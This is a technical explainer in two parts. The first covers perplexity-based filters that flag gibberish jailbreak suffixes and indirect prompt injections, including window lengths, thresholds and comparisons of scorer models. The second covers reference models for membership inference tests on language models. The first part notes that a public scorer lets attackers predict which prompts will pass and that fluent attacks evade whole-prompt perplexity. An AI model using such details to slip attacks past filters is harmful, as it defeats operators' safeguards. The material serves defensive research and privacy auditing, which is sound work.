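When a filter averages surprisal over a whole prompt, ordinary text dilutes any gibberish. Suppose a 200-token prompt contains 20 tokens of gibberish at 9 nats each, and the other 180 tokens average 3 nats. The overall average is (20 × 9 + 180 × 3) / 200 = 3.6 nats, which is a perplexity of 37. Without the gibberish, the perplexity would be 20, and ordinary prompts differ from one another by far more than that.

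A windowed filter cuts the prompt into chunks of $w$ tokens and uses the highest average of any chunk:

$$S_w(x) = \max_j \; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=(j-1)w+1}^{jw} -\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

In the example, a ten-token window inside the gibberish averages 9 nats per token, a perplexity of about 8,100, no matter how long the rest of the prompt is.

A window that is too long can miss gibberish by averaging it with ordinary text. If windows of $w$ tokens don't overlap, the gibberish must have at least $2w-1$ tokens to guarantee that one window lies wholly inside it. Ten-token windows are short enough in the example, but a 20-token window might cover ten tokens of gibberish and ten of ordinary text, which average only 6 nats. Very short windows can flag ordinary text, because a single rare name can push one over the threshold.

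Windows also cause more false alarms on long prompts, because the filter uses the highest score among a prompt's windows. Suppose 0.1% of ordinary windows exceed the threshold. If windows are independent, a chat message with two windows has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, while a document with 200 windows has an 18% chance. Long documents therefore need a higher threshold than short messages to keep the same false alarm rate.

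Jain and colleagues set each scorer's threshold at the score of the highest-scoring AdvBench request, so a single odd request determines the threshold. The search that Alon and Kamfonas used requires labelled examples of the attacks. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* fixed an acceptable false positive rate on ordinary emails and then counted the attacks caught. Google's approach makes scorers easiest to compare, because each one has about the same false positive rate. With any of these approaches, the operator has to set a new threshold for every new scorer, partly because perplexity depends on the tokenizer.

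### The protected model, a small model or a table of counts

| | Protected model | Small separate model | N-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | little, if the operator runs the model | one pass through a small model | table lookups |
| Context for each token | the whole conversation | usually the prompt alone | the previous token or few tokens |
| Can outsiders reproduce the score? | not if the weights are private | yes, if the model is public | yes, if the counts are public |
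| Does updating the chatbot change the score? | yes | no | no |

The protected model already has to process the whole prompt, but serving software normally calculates output probabilities only at the last position. A filter needs them at every position. The extra computation is small in LLaMA-2-7B, where the layer that produces these probabilities holds about 2% of the parameters.

The protected model can also use the earlier conversation when it scores a prompt. Alon and Kamfonas scored 6,994 messages from conversations with GPT-4, each without the messages before it. Some were single words such as "yes", "continue" and "thanks", and GPT-2 couldn't compute a perplexity for these because a one-token text has no earlier token to predict it from. "Yes" is a very predictable reply to a question, so a model with the question in its context would give it a low perplexity.

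When the chatbot itself scores the prompts, every update to it changes the scores, so the operator has to reset the threshold each time. A separate scorer avoids this because it stays the same when the chatbot changes. It is also the only option for operators whose chatbot interface doesn't return prompt probabilities.

NVIDIA uses a small separate scorer in NeMo Guardrails, its toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* names GPT-2 large, with 774 million parameters, as the scorer for two checks. One relates a prompt's length to its perplexity. The other measures the perplexity of the prompt's beginning and end, which limits how much the rest of the prompt can dilute the score. The sample threshold for this second check is 1,845.65, almost double the 997 that Alon and Kamfonas found best for GPT-2, although the two thresholds apply to different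 parts of the prompt and possibly to different sizes of GPT-2. The sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* gives the checks their own server address, so the scorer can run on separate hardware. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so an operator has to score longer documents in pieces.

If the protected model's weights are private, using it to score prompts makes it harder for attackers to predict which prompts will pass. With a public scorer and a published threshold, anyone can work this out in advance. Keeping the threshold private helps somewhat. An open-weight chatbot has no secrecy advantage over GPT-2 as a scorer, because the weights of both are public.

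An n-gram model is cheaper still. It has no neural network and predicts each token from the $n-1$ tokens before it, using counts from a large body of text. For pairs of tokens, or bigrams,

$$p(b \mid a) = \frac{\text{count}(a, b)}{\text{count}(a)}$$

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) builds a filter that needs no graphics card, using bigram counts over a trillion tokens of Dolma, a public training corpus. The counts give the probability that one token follows another. If a token occurs a million times and a second token follows it 50,000 times, the second has a probability of 0.05 and a surprisal of 3.0 nats. If it follows only 20 times, its surprisal is 10.8 nats. The filter averages surprisal over windows of eight tokens, and its threshold lets through 99.9% of natural text.

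The n-gram filter has two other attractions. Perplexities from different language models aren't comparable, whereas one table of counts puts the prompts for every chatbot on the same scale. And when the filter flags a prompt, the operator can look up which pairs of tokens were rare and how often each occurred. The weakness is that a bigram model has no information beyond the previous token, so it can't measure whether a sentence makes sense as a whole. (A filter based on characters per token is simpler again, but it looks for a different kind of text.)

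### What happens when only the scorer changes?

Jain and colleagues' five scorers differed little in the attacks they caught. Only ChatGLM-6B missed as many as 1%, and only when it averaged over the whole prompt. The share of ordinary instructions wrongly flagged varied much more:

| Scorer | Whole prompt | Ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4.4% | 2.5% |
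| Guanaco-7B | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.1% | 14.8% |

Different tokenizers could explain some of this, but not the gap between Vicuna and Guanaco, which are both fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B and use the same tokenizer. Vicuna flagged nearly twice as many instructions as Guanaco when the filter averaged over the whole prompt, but Guanaco flagged slightly more when the filter used windows.

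The experiment is good evidence that all five models could recognise the gibberish attacks of 2023, but weak evidence about which of them an operator should choose. It does not show that Falcon separates attacks from ordinary prompts better than Vicuna does. Each model had its own threshold, set by the highest-scoring AdvBench request, and nearly every attack scored above it. Vicuna's threshold might have been much higher without missing more attacks, which would also have reduced its false alarms. AdvBench consists of short English requests, so its highest score is a strict limit for more varied instructions.

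Google's tests on Gemini hold the false positive rate close to constant. They concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI assistant will read, such as an email. The filter scored only the retrieved email, so the rest of the conversation couldn't dilute the result. These are the detection rates for strings that people can't read:

| Scorer | Model the attack strings targeted | Attacks caught | False positives |
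|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 | 90% | 0.6% |

The two Gemini 1.5 Pro rows differ by more than the Flash row differs from the first Pro row, so the strings being filtered seem to have affected the results more than the choice of Gemini model did. The samples were probably small, because the 68% appears elsewhere in the paper as 68.75%, which would be 11 catches out of 16. With samples of that size, the gap between Flash and Pro could easily be chance.

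More recent evidence comes from Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, who compared six chat models as scorers. Each scored 1,012 prompts from five automated attack methods and 1,012 ordinary prompts. The researchers picked the ordinary prompts separately for each scorer, so that their perplexities matched those of the more readable attacks. Whole-prompt perplexity therefore had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 by design. Windows did better:

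| Scorer | One token | Ten tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A one-token window scores a prompt by its single most surprising token. Qwen2.5-7B did best with this window, well ahead of LLaMA-2-7B. Using a larger model from the same family rarely made much difference, as is also true of machine-text detectors. Many of the smaller gaps in the table mean little, because the results for one scorer often varied by 0.05 or more between subsets of the data. The ordinary prompts used for testing also differed between scorers, so even Qwen's lead may not be entirely due to the model.

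Windows of 20 tokens did worst or tied for worst with every scorer, probably because they mixed attack text with the ordinary text around it. In Google's tests, however, 20 tokens was the best length, and the filter caught 81% of attacks with no false positives and about 90% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. The best length seems to vary with both the attacks and the scorer, so an operator can't simply copy one from another study.

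Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose replacing the window with a running total. Their detector uses the entropy of the scorer's prediction at each position. It first calculates the median and spread of the entropy over the system prompt, which is the fixed set of instructions that an operator puts before every conversation. It then converts the entropy at each token of the user's message into a standardized value $z_t$, where 0 is typical of the system prompt, and updates

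$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + z_t)$$

An alarm goes off when $W_t$ crosses a threshold. Suppose $z_t$ averages 0 in ordinary text and 0.5 in an attack string. A single value of 0.5 could easily come from ordinary text, but after 20 tokens of an attack string the total is around 10, while the positive and negative values in ordinary text mostly cancel out.

With LLaMA-2-7B, the running total had an AUROC of 0.88 using entropy and 0.92 using surprisal. A filter that used only the most surprising token had an AUROC of 0.78 with the same surprisals. Switching from the one-token filter to the running total therefore gained 0.14, about as much as keeping the one-token filter and replacing LLaMA-2-7B with Qwen2.5-7B.

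### Why do code, links and mathematics cause false alarms?

A better scorer can reduce its divergence from whoever wrote the text, but not the text's entropy.

Even with a perfect scoring model, a filter that uses raw surprisal can't make allowance for strings that are supposed to be random. Links are the clearest example, because many web addresses end in a random identifier. If the identifier has 11 characters, each chosen from 64 possibilities, a perfect scorer gives it an average surprisal of 11 × ln 64 = 45.7 nats. If the tokenizer splits it into six tokens, that is 7.6 nats per token, a perplexity of about 2,000. If the other four tokens in a ten-token window have 0.5 nats each, the window averages 4.8 nats per token. Passwords, serial numbers and the arbitrary figures in a mathematics problem have the same effect.

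Code is different, because much of it is repetitive and follows strict rules. GPT-2 was trained mainly on web pages linked from Reddit, which contain little code, so a large part of its surprisal on a program is probably divergence. A newer scorer trained on plenty of code should raise fewer false alarms on programs, and the same goes for mathematical notation and for languages that were rare in GPT-2's training data. None of these experiments reports false alarms on code separately for each scorer, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

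Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text, divides actual surprisal by expected surprisal, and this correction might help with links. Where a model predicts that random characters will come next, its expected surprisal is also high, so the ratio stays near 1. Random strings of tokens still scored well above human writing in Hans and colleagues' tests, so the correction doesn't necessarily stop a filter from detecting gibberish.

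Very short prompts are a separate problem because the first few tokens of any text have little context and are hard to predict. A three-token prompt with surprisals of 9, 7 and 5 nats has an average of 7 nats and a perplexity of about 1,100, which is over Alon and Kamfonas's threshold. If the same three tokens open a 60-token prompt whose other tokens average 3 nats, the perplexity is only about 25. Alon and Kamfonas found some ordinary prompts with perplexities ten times those of the attacks.

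They dealt with this by giving a classifier the prompt's length in tokens as well as its perplexity. Length helped because the attack prompts had suffixes attached and were fairly long. They measured success with F2, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and gives more weight to the share of attacks caught. On their test data, a perplexity threshold of 400 scored 83.3%, a threshold of 1,000 scored 87.2% and the two-feature classifier scored 94.2%. Without the jailbreaks written by people, the threshold of 1,000 scored 91.6% and the classifier scored 99.1%. All the machine-generated attacks came from one tool with its default settings, so the classifier may have learned how long that tool's prompts tend to be.

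False alarms matter less if a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal, as Jain and colleagues recommend. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this with LLaMA Guard, a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe and took about half a second for each. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, they sent the guard only the prompts flagged by a filter that used less compute. The best windowed filter cut the guard's calls by 18% and the running total cut them by 42%, both with about the same F1 as checking every prompt. The ordinary prompts in that stream had unusually high perplexities, so the filters could well save more calls on everyday traffic.

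## What should the reference model be in a membership inference test?

Ideally, the reference model is a twin of the target that had the same training without the passage in question. An auditor can get fairly close to this for a fine-tuned model, and membership tests on fine-tuned models can work very well. For a large pretrained model, hardly anyone but the developer could afford to train a twin. Auditors use public models instead, which rarely bring the AUROC above 0.6. Many of the better published results come from benchmarks whose members and non-members differ in date or topic. (A member is a text in the target's training data, and a non-member is any other text.)

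### Why isn't low surprisal enough?

As with the software licence and the memoir earlier, some texts are easy for every model to predict, so a membership test should measure how much lower the target's surprisal is than a reference model's. If the target averages 2.0 nats per token on passage A and 3.0 on passage B, and a reference that trained on neither averages 2.1 and 3.6, the target's advantage is 0.1 nats on A and 0.6 on B. B is therefore more likely to have been in the target's training data, even though A has the lower surprisal.

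This works only if B was missing from the reference's training data. If the reference also trained on B and gives it 2.9 nats, the target's advantage on B becomes −0.1, which no longer indicates that the target trained on B.

Both problems show up in a simple identity. Let $L_T(x)$ be the target's average surprisal on a text $x$ and $L_R(x)$ the reference's. Let $L_0(x)$ be the average surprisal under the ideal reference, which has the target's architecture, training procedure and data distribution, but trained without $x$. Then

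$$L_R(x) - L_T(x) = \big[L_0(x) - L_T(x)\big] + \big[L_R(x) - L_0(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of training on $x$, which the auditor wants to measure. The second is the error from using an imperfect reference. If that error were the same for every text, it would shift all the scores equally and leave their ranking unchanged, so a reference can predict text much worse than the target and still be useful. Errors that vary between texts can distort the ranking. For example, a reference that predicts chemistry poorly gives chemistry papers a high surprisal, which makes them look like members whether or not the target trained on them.

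Even the ideal reference isn't perfect, because training is partly random, so the first bracket is rarely exactly zero for a non-member.

### LiRA and RMIA

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, deals with this randomness by using many references. They share the target's architecture and training algorithm, as *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) explains. The auditor trains each one on a different random sample of the data, so that about half of them train on any given passage. The auditor then fits one normal curve to the scores from the references that trained on the passage and another to the scores from the rest. The membership score is

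$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{in}}\big(L_T(x)\big)}{p_{\mathrm{out}}\big(L_T(x)\big)}$$

Suppose reference models trained without passage B average 3.6 nats on it and those trained with it average 3.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. The target model's score of 3.0 nats is then about 79 times as likely if it was trained on B as if it wasn't. If the standard deviation were 0.6, the same score would be only 1.6 times as likely. A single reference model can't distinguish these cases because it gives no information about the spread.

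This is the online version of LiRA, and it requires new references for any passage that none of the existing ones trained on. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes the offline version, which uses only references that were not trained on the passage and estimates how often a non-member would get such an extreme score. For passage B, the estimate is 0.13% with the smaller standard deviation and 16% with the larger one.

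LiRA takes a lot of compute. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) used 256 reference models for an image classifier, and each picture was in the training data of half of them.

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed the robust membership inference attack (RMIA) to work with one or two references. It compares the text with a population of other texts $z$, which are ordinary samples from the same distribution:

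$$\alpha(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{\text{average of } p_R(x) \text{ over references}}, \qquad \mathrm{RMIA}(x) = \text{share of } z \text{ with } \frac{\alpha(x)}{\alpha(z)} \ge \gamma$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities under the target model and a reference model, and $\gamma$ is a constant of at least 1. If $\gamma$ is 1 and passage B's ratio is at least as high as those of 9,700 out of 10,000 population texts, B scores 0.97.

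The population mainly helps the auditor choose a threshold. With $\gamma$ at 1, flagging texts that score at least 0.97 should give a false positive rate of about 3%. Comparing $x$ with the population can't improve the ranking of texts for a given target, because the share of population texts that $x$ beats never falls as $\alpha(x)$ rises. When Hayes and colleagues dropped the population and used $\alpha(x)$ alone, the AUROC was almost unchanged. They also point out that a false positive rate of 0.01% requires at least 10,000 population texts, because a smaller population makes the scores too coarse.

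In tests on image classifiers with a single reference model, Zarifzadeh and colleagues' method, RMIA, had an AUROC at least 25% higher than LiRA's. In online tests on a language model of 140 million parameters, Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA did better with one or two references, RMIA did better with four, and LiRA was ahead again with more than 16. With four references, the AUROC was 0.594 for LiRA and 0.643 for RMIA. With 64, it was 0.678 for LiRA and 0.658 for RMIA. In an offline test on a smaller model, with about 64 references per text, RMIA did better. An auditor who can use only a few references, or can't retrain them for each passage, therefore has some reason to prefer RMIA.

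### How similar must the reference's training data be?

In *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 on news summaries, tweets and Wikipedia excerpts, then tested for membership using reference models trained on different data. Every reference model had the same architecture as the target. The table shows the percentage of members detected at a 1% false positive rate, so random guessing would score about 1%.

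| Reference | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain surprisal) | 3.5% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 4.2% | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on similar data | 4.9% | 6.6% | not tested |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on other texts from the same dataset | 18.9% | 13.9% | 11.7% |

The row for similar data shows the better of two references. For news, one was trained on other categories of the same news collection and the other on summaries from a different collection with overlapping topics. Both had as many training texts as the target but were hardly better than GPT-2 without fine-tuning. For tweets, the similar data were only 20,000 to 25,000 tweets about mental health or offensive language, compared with the target's 150,000, so part of the gap in the tweet column may come from the amount of data.

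The reference from the same dataset loses its advantage at a stricter threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, it identified 0.16% of the news members, the same as plain GPT-2. This figure is imprecise because the threshold allows only about six false positives among 60,000 non-members. Still, even a reference with the right data doesn't guarantee good results where false accusations matter most.

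### Public models as references

An auditor of a pretrained model can't easily get a reference with the right data. Developers collect most of the text they can find on the web, so independently built training sets overlap. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried eight public models as references for Pythia, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile. These are the AUROCs for a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model:

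| Reference | Parameters | Wikipedia | Web pages | Medical papers | Preprints | Hacker News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain surprisal) | – | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.506 | 0.527 | 0.518 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 82M | 0.510 | 0.525 | 0.498 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 0.514 | 0.548 | 0.504 | 0.546 | 0.534 |
| OPT | 1.3B | 0.522 | 0.555 | 0.523 | 0.541 | 0.545 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3B | 0.528 | 0.538 | 0.531 | 0.555 | 0.559 |
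| SILO | 1.4B | 0.529 | 0.541 | 0.524 | 0.540 | 0.453 |
| Pythia | 1.4B | 0.517 | 0.555 | 0.533 | 0.581 | 0.561 |
| StableLM | 3B | 0.579 | 0.582 | 0.559 | 0.555 | 0.565 |
| LLaMA | 7B | 0.546 | 0.545 | 0.538 | 0.538 | 0.545 |

Each test used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so chance typically moves an AUROC by about 0.013, and many of the differences between references are too small to mean much. StableLM was the best choice overall, although its training data overlap heavily with the Pile. Duan and colleagues suggest that its much larger training set lets it predict non-members about as well as the target does. That explanation is incomplete, because LLaMA also trained on trillions of tokens and has more than twice as many parameters, but did worse as a reference on all five kinds of text.

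GPT-Neo and the smaller Pythia had also trained on the Pile, including the members. They still gave a weak signal, presumably because a model with 12 billion parameters memorizes more than one with 1.4 billion. When the target also had 1.4 billion parameters, the AUROC with the Pythia reference fell to 0.476 on Wikipedia and 0.484 on preprints, as in the example of passage B, where the reference had trained on the passage.

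A reference that suits one target may not suit another. With StableLM as the reference for OLMo-7B, a model trained on different data, the AUROC was no better than chance: 0.488 on Wikipedia and 0.499 on C4, a collection of web pages. Averaging the scores from all eight references didn't help with Pythia. The references use different tokenizers, so their average surprisals per token aren't on the same scale.

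### How well does a nearly ideal reference work?

These weak results could mean that the references were poor, or that a pretrained model retains too little about individual texts for any test to detect. Hayes and colleagues' experiment helps separate the two explanations because they trained the references themselves, using the target's architecture and random samples from the same pool of C4 texts.

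With the 140-million-parameter target, the AUROC rose from roughly 0.56 with one reference to 0.63 with eight and 0.68 with 64. Going from 128 to 256 added almost nothing. A better set of references therefore helps a lot, but even hundreds of nearly ideal ones left the AUROC below 0.7. Each reference also takes about as much compute to train as the target.

Even the most confident decisions weren't reliable enough to support an accusation. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the likeliest members, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. The results for individual texts also depended on the training run. Across 64 target models trained on different samples, the chance of correctly identifying a given member averaged 54%, with a typical standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Longer texts and those that came late in training were easier to identify.

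Repeating the training data makes a much bigger difference. When a 140-million-parameter model was trained repeatedly on about 524,000 texts, LiRA's AUROC was 0.60 after one pass, 0.86 after two, 0.94 after three and nearly 1 after 13. Developers of large models usually train on most of their data about once, which largely explains why membership tests on those models do so badly.

### Why are larger targets easier to test?

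A model with more parameters can fit both the patterns that texts share and the peculiarities of individual texts, so training on a text lowers its surprisal more than it would in a smaller model. In Duan and colleagues' tests on the whole Pile, with StableLM as the reference, the AUROC was 0.511 for a target with 160 million parameters and 0.558 for one with 12 billion.

The number of parameters matters mainly in relation to the amount of training data. Hayes and colleagues trained models of many sizes on the same 8.3 million texts, and LiRA caught more members as the models grew. When they instead increased the data in proportion to the parameters, as developers often do, the trend disappeared:

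| Target's parameters | 10M | 85M | 140M | 302M | 489M | 604M | 1,018M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA's AUROC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues had expected a roughly flat line and can't fully explain the ups and downs.

Duan and colleagues found a related pattern within single training runs, where membership tests on Pythia's checkpoints worked best a few thousand steps in and then gradually got worse as the model processed more text. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. An auditor could use that ratio to estimate the risk without training any reference models.

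### Fine-tuned targets

The obvious reference for a fine-tuned model is the checkpoint from before fine-tuning, which is often public. It has the same architecture and tokenizer as the target, and it normally hasn't trained on the private texts in question. But fine-tuning also improves the target's predictions on the subject in general, so the checkpoint's surprisal is too high on every text in that subject, by an amount that varies from text to text. This probably explains why plain GPT-2 was such a poor reference in Mattern and colleagues' tests.

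Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, kept this reference and changed the score. Their test, EZ-MIA, uses only the positions where the target's top prediction is wrong. At each one, it takes the change in the correct token's log probability from the checkpoint to the target, then divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases:

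$$\mathrm{EZ}(x) = \frac{\sum_{t\in\mathcal{E}} \max(\delta_t, 0)}{\sum_{t\in\mathcal{E}} \max(-\delta_t, 0)}, \qquad \delta_t = \log p_T(x_t\mid x_{<t}) - \log p_R(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of those positions. With changes of +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, the score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Doubling all three changes leaves the score at 4, so texts with generally volatile predictions don't get extreme scores.

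Wrong predictions carry more information about membership because training pushes harder on them. The push that a training step gives to the correct token is proportional to one minus its current probability, so a token at 0.95 gets a push of 0.05 and a token at 0.10 gets 0.90. Non-members get no direct push, so members differ from them most where the model still predicts badly.

Ilić and colleagues compared EZ-MIA with other tests on GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on 10,000 texts from each of three datasets. The table gives the share of members detected at a 1% false positive rate.

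| Test | WikiText | AG News | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain surprisal | 4.1% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Reference's surprisal minus target's | 5.2% | 2.0% | 14.7% |
| SPV-MIA | 17.5% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| EZ-MIA | 66.3% | 39.4% | 82.6% |

EZ-MIA and the simple subtraction use the same reference, so the large difference in their results comes entirely from the score. An auditor who had tried only the subtraction might have concluded that the checkpoint was a bad reference.

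SPV-MIA, an earlier test, creates its reference by self-prompting. The auditor has the target generate text, then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on it. This is meant to give the reference the target's general knowledge of the subject without exposing it to the members. The method assumes that the target's output resembles its training data without repeating it. If the target recites members, the reference is trained on them too, which undermines the comparison. SPV-MIA also compares each text with paraphrases, so its results don't show how much the self-prompted reference contributes.

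Ilić and colleagues isolated the reference's contribution by running EZ-MIA with different ones on GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on XSum's news articles:

| Reference | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL before fine-tuning | 0.895 |
| GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on the target's output | 0.891 |
| GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | 0.864 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.789 |
| GPT-2 XL with random weights | 0.591 |

Self-prompting did not improve performance here, and it required four rounds of extra training. Using the checkpoint fine-tuned on an unrelated subject as the reference reduced performance only slightly, while using the much smaller DistilGPT-2 reduced it by more than 0.1. An auditor without access to the original checkpoint would therefore do better with a related model of the same size than with a small model from the same family, at least for this target.

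A poor reference can also produce false positives. In a test on articles of varying length, the non-members that EZ-MIA wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. The reference predicted these short texts unusually badly.

The way the developer fine-tuned the target matters even more than the reference. Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights, while LoRA, a cheaper method, trains only a small set of added ones. On XSum, EZ-MIA caught these shares of members:

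| Target | Fine-tuning | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | full | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | full | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| Llama 2, 7B | full | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| GPT-2, 124M | LoRA | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | LoRA | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2, 7B | LoRA | 17.6% | 4.3% |

Ilić and colleagues conclude that the risk depends mainly on the fine-tuning method rather than model size. Size still has a large effect at the stricter threshold, where the share for fully fine-tuned models rises from a third to nearly all as model size increases. More training data lowers the risk. In a test with another model, increasing the number of members from 10,000 to 250,000 reduced EZ-MIA's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.72 and that of the simple subtraction from 0.68 to 0.60.

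### Tests that avoid a reference model

Several tests estimate a text's difficulty without a second language model. Each replaces the reference with an assumption.

| Test | Score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | surprisal divided by the text's size after compression with zlib | hard text compresses badly |
| Min-K% Prob | average surprisal of the least likely tokens, for example the bottom 20% | non-members contain more very unlikely tokens |
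| Min-K%++ | the same kind of average, after centring and scaling each token's log probability | training makes the actual token stand out from its alternatives |
| Neighbouring texts | surprisal minus the average surprisal of slightly altered copies | an altered copy is as likely as the original unless the target trained on the original |

Compression exploits only repeated strings, so the compressed size is small for a list of identical lines but not for a famous poem. The target model probably assigns the poem a high likelihood because it occurs all over the web, and dividing by the compressed size doesn't correct for that.

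Min-K% Prob ignores the easy tokens that nearly every text contains, but a non-member text written in plain language has no very unlikely tokens either. Min-K%++ partly allows for this by using the same centring as some machine-text detectors. However, on Ilić and colleagues' three fine-tuned GPT-2 models, its AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.73 to 0.74 for plain surprisal.

Mattern and colleagues proposed the neighbour test, which resembles DetectGPT. BERT, a model that fills in missing words, suggests replacements for one word at a time, and the test keeps the 100 most likely altered copies. On the fine-tuned GPT-2 targets, it caught 8.3% of the members in news, 7.4% in tweets and 2.3% in Wikipedia excerpts at a 1% false positive rate. These rates were higher than those for every reference model except the ones trained on the same dataset.

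The assumption behind it is doubtful, because replacing a word can raise a text's surprisal whether or not the target trained on the original. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in members with words of similar meaning. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members, plain surprisal flagged only 2.5% of the altered preprints and 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia texts. The altered members therefore looked less like members than ordinary non-members did. Such tests can also easily miss a lightly edited copy of a training text, which a copyright holder might care about as much as an exact copy.

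Altered copies can also be too close to the original. In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) studied this with image classifiers, using the target's scores on similar pictures in place of scores from LiRA's reference models. When the pictures were very similar to a member, the target had effectively memorized them too, so their scores resembled a member's. Scores on more heavily altered pictures were closer to those from reference models trained without the member. Scoring the similar pictures with an early checkpoint of the target also helped, because the model had not yet memorized much. This usually requires access to the training run, and nobody has shown that it works as well for text.

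The target can also serve as its own reference. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) recomputes the target's probabilities at a different temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens them. A temperature above 1 flattens them, which is meant to imitate a model with less training. Suppose the target gives three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. At a temperature of 2, these become about 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21. If the text contains the first token, that token's log probability is 0.31 nats higher under the target than under the flattened version. If the text contains either of the others, the log probability is 0.73 nats lower. But both sets of probabilities come from the target, so they give no independent evidence of how hard the text would be for a model that hadn't trained on it.

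### Do the benchmarks measure membership?

Researchers seldom know exactly which texts a commercial model trained on, so they commonly use old texts as members and texts from after the model's release as non-members. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, does this with Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after the start of 2023. But a test can then succeed by recognising the date.

This can mislead badly. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a word-counting classifier with no access to any target model caught 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false positive rate, far more than the best membership test on that benchmark. Filtering causes a similar problem. Duan and colleagues' benchmark, MIMIR, removes non-members that overlap too much with the training data, so those that remain are unusual for their kind. On some versions of MIMIR, a word-counting classifier reached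 an AUROC of 0.86.

Duan and colleagues measured the effect using the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model as the target and StableLM as the reference. The date split replaces the Wikipedia non-members with articles from August 2023 or later. The strict filter keeps only medical papers that share at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data.

| Test | Wikipedia, same period | Wikipedia, date split | Medical papers | Medical papers, strict filter |
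|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain surprisal | 0.516 | 0.680 | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 | 0.559 | 0.595 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.517 | 0.719 | 0.512 | 0.792 |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.607 | 0.506 | 0.772 |
| Neighbouring texts | 0.520 | 0.626 | 0.497 | 0.737 |

The date split inflates the reference test's score more than the other tests' scores. StableLM, the reference, was trained on newer text than Pythia, the target, so it handled the recent articles relatively well, and Pythia's disadvantage made them look like non-members. The strict filter inflates the reference test's score least, because unusual medical papers are hard for both models and subtracting the reference's surprisal cancels most of the false signal. As a result, the reference test is the best of the five on ordinary medical papers and the worst on filtered ones, although the target and reference are the same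 in both cases.

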